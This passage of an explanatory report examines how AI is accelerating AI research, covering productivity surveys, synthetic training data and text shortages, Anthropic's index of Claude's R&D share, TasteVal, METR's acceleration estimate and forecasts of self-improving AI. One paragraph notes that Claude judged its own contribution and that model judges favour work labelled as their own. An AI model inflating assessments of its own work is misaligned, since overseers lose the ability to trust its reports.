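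Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that a newer Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the 15% threshold. The total gain would have to be about ninefold to reach it.

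Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain comes to only 4% a point. But the threshold is uncertain. One newer estimate in their review puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the fourfold gain would pass it. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold again, and such growth is likely, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

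The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. They expect any acceleration to appear first in tasks whose answers are easy to check. Machine labels are also most reliable on those tasks, so they could make the acceleration more uneven.

### When human-written text runs out

A shortage of text would hold back pre-training even if every other kind of data became free. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. They forecast that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same pace.

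Machine-written text postpones that date, but exponential growth in training sets limits the delay. If models write half of the training text, developers need half as much from people, which delays the shortage by the time a training set takes to double. Replacing 90% of the human text delays it by 3.3 doublings. K2-Horizon's pre-training data was about 45% synthetic, which corresponds to a delay of less than one doubling. Its remaining tokens, roughly 12 trillion, are about 4% of Epoch's estimated stock, so its developers were not close to the limit on quantity.

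Good text may run out much sooner. Hugging Face used machine labels to pick out the most educational 9% of FineWeb, and a developer who used only text of that standard would reach the limit about 3.5 doublings of dataset size earlier. Developers can have models rewrite good pages in new forms, but this adds few new facts. They can also do more of their training with reinforcement learning, but good tasks for it are scarce too.

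### Measuring AI's share of research

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to a Chinese news report on the index, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

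Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a six-level scale. Claude was therefore judging its own contribution, which is a reason for caution given how model judges treat work labelled as their own.

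As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, research would go 1.35 times as fast if the work that Claude leads once took 26% of the time and now took none. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work that people still lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude and the tasks it leads may have been quick ones.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured a narrower skill, choosing experiments. They tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 graphics processor for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the standard.

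The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The leading models' advantage in computing time had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period.

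A model that learns as much from half the processor time has partly substituted better judgement for computing power, which is consistent with Whitfill and Wu's first estimate. However, these tasks ran on a single processor and gave quick feedback, so the results can't show whether better judgement also reduces the need for large experiments.

Models do worse on questions that no experiment can settle quickly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. In the best reported result, a model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for guessing.

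Neither Anthropic's index nor TasteVal measures labelling separately. Anthropic's figure covers all of model development. TasteVal's eight tasks include choosing pre-training data and modelling human preferences, but Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't train on them, and they report the results for all eight tasks together.

#### From faster researchers to faster progress

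METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking for an overall acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main result, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

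METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8 times. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. The public figures don't show how much of the gain came from labels, code or better experiments.

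When researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by a smaller factor, and people disagree about how much smaller. After the survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a boost roughly ten times larger than the observed one. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

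Amdahl's law implies that if a fivefold boost to researchers' work doubles the pace of progress, that work takes up 63% of the research process. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold boost, the share is 51%. Unlimited help would speed up research 2.7 times in the first case and 2.1 times in the second. Labelling is only part of what researchers and their contractors do, so the limit for labelling alone must be lower, unless cheap labels also open up new projects.

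### Forecasts of acceleration

Forecasts have changed quickly. In an August 2025 METR pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. By May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

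Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. With their measured trend, its estimate of when AI would far surpass people moved from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that skill on eight small tasks carries over to research at a leading company and that the three-month doubling continues.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration METR reported compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace isn't enough to show that it will compound. Compounding would require a feedback strength above 1, and Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate was below that. However, they had few data points from the months when METR found the acceleration, and METR found no obvious bottleneck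 that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Anthropic has also described a future in which AI systems fully improve themselves. The Decoder reports that in this scenario, only computing power limits the pace of progress. Labels would then matter mainly because models use chips to make them.
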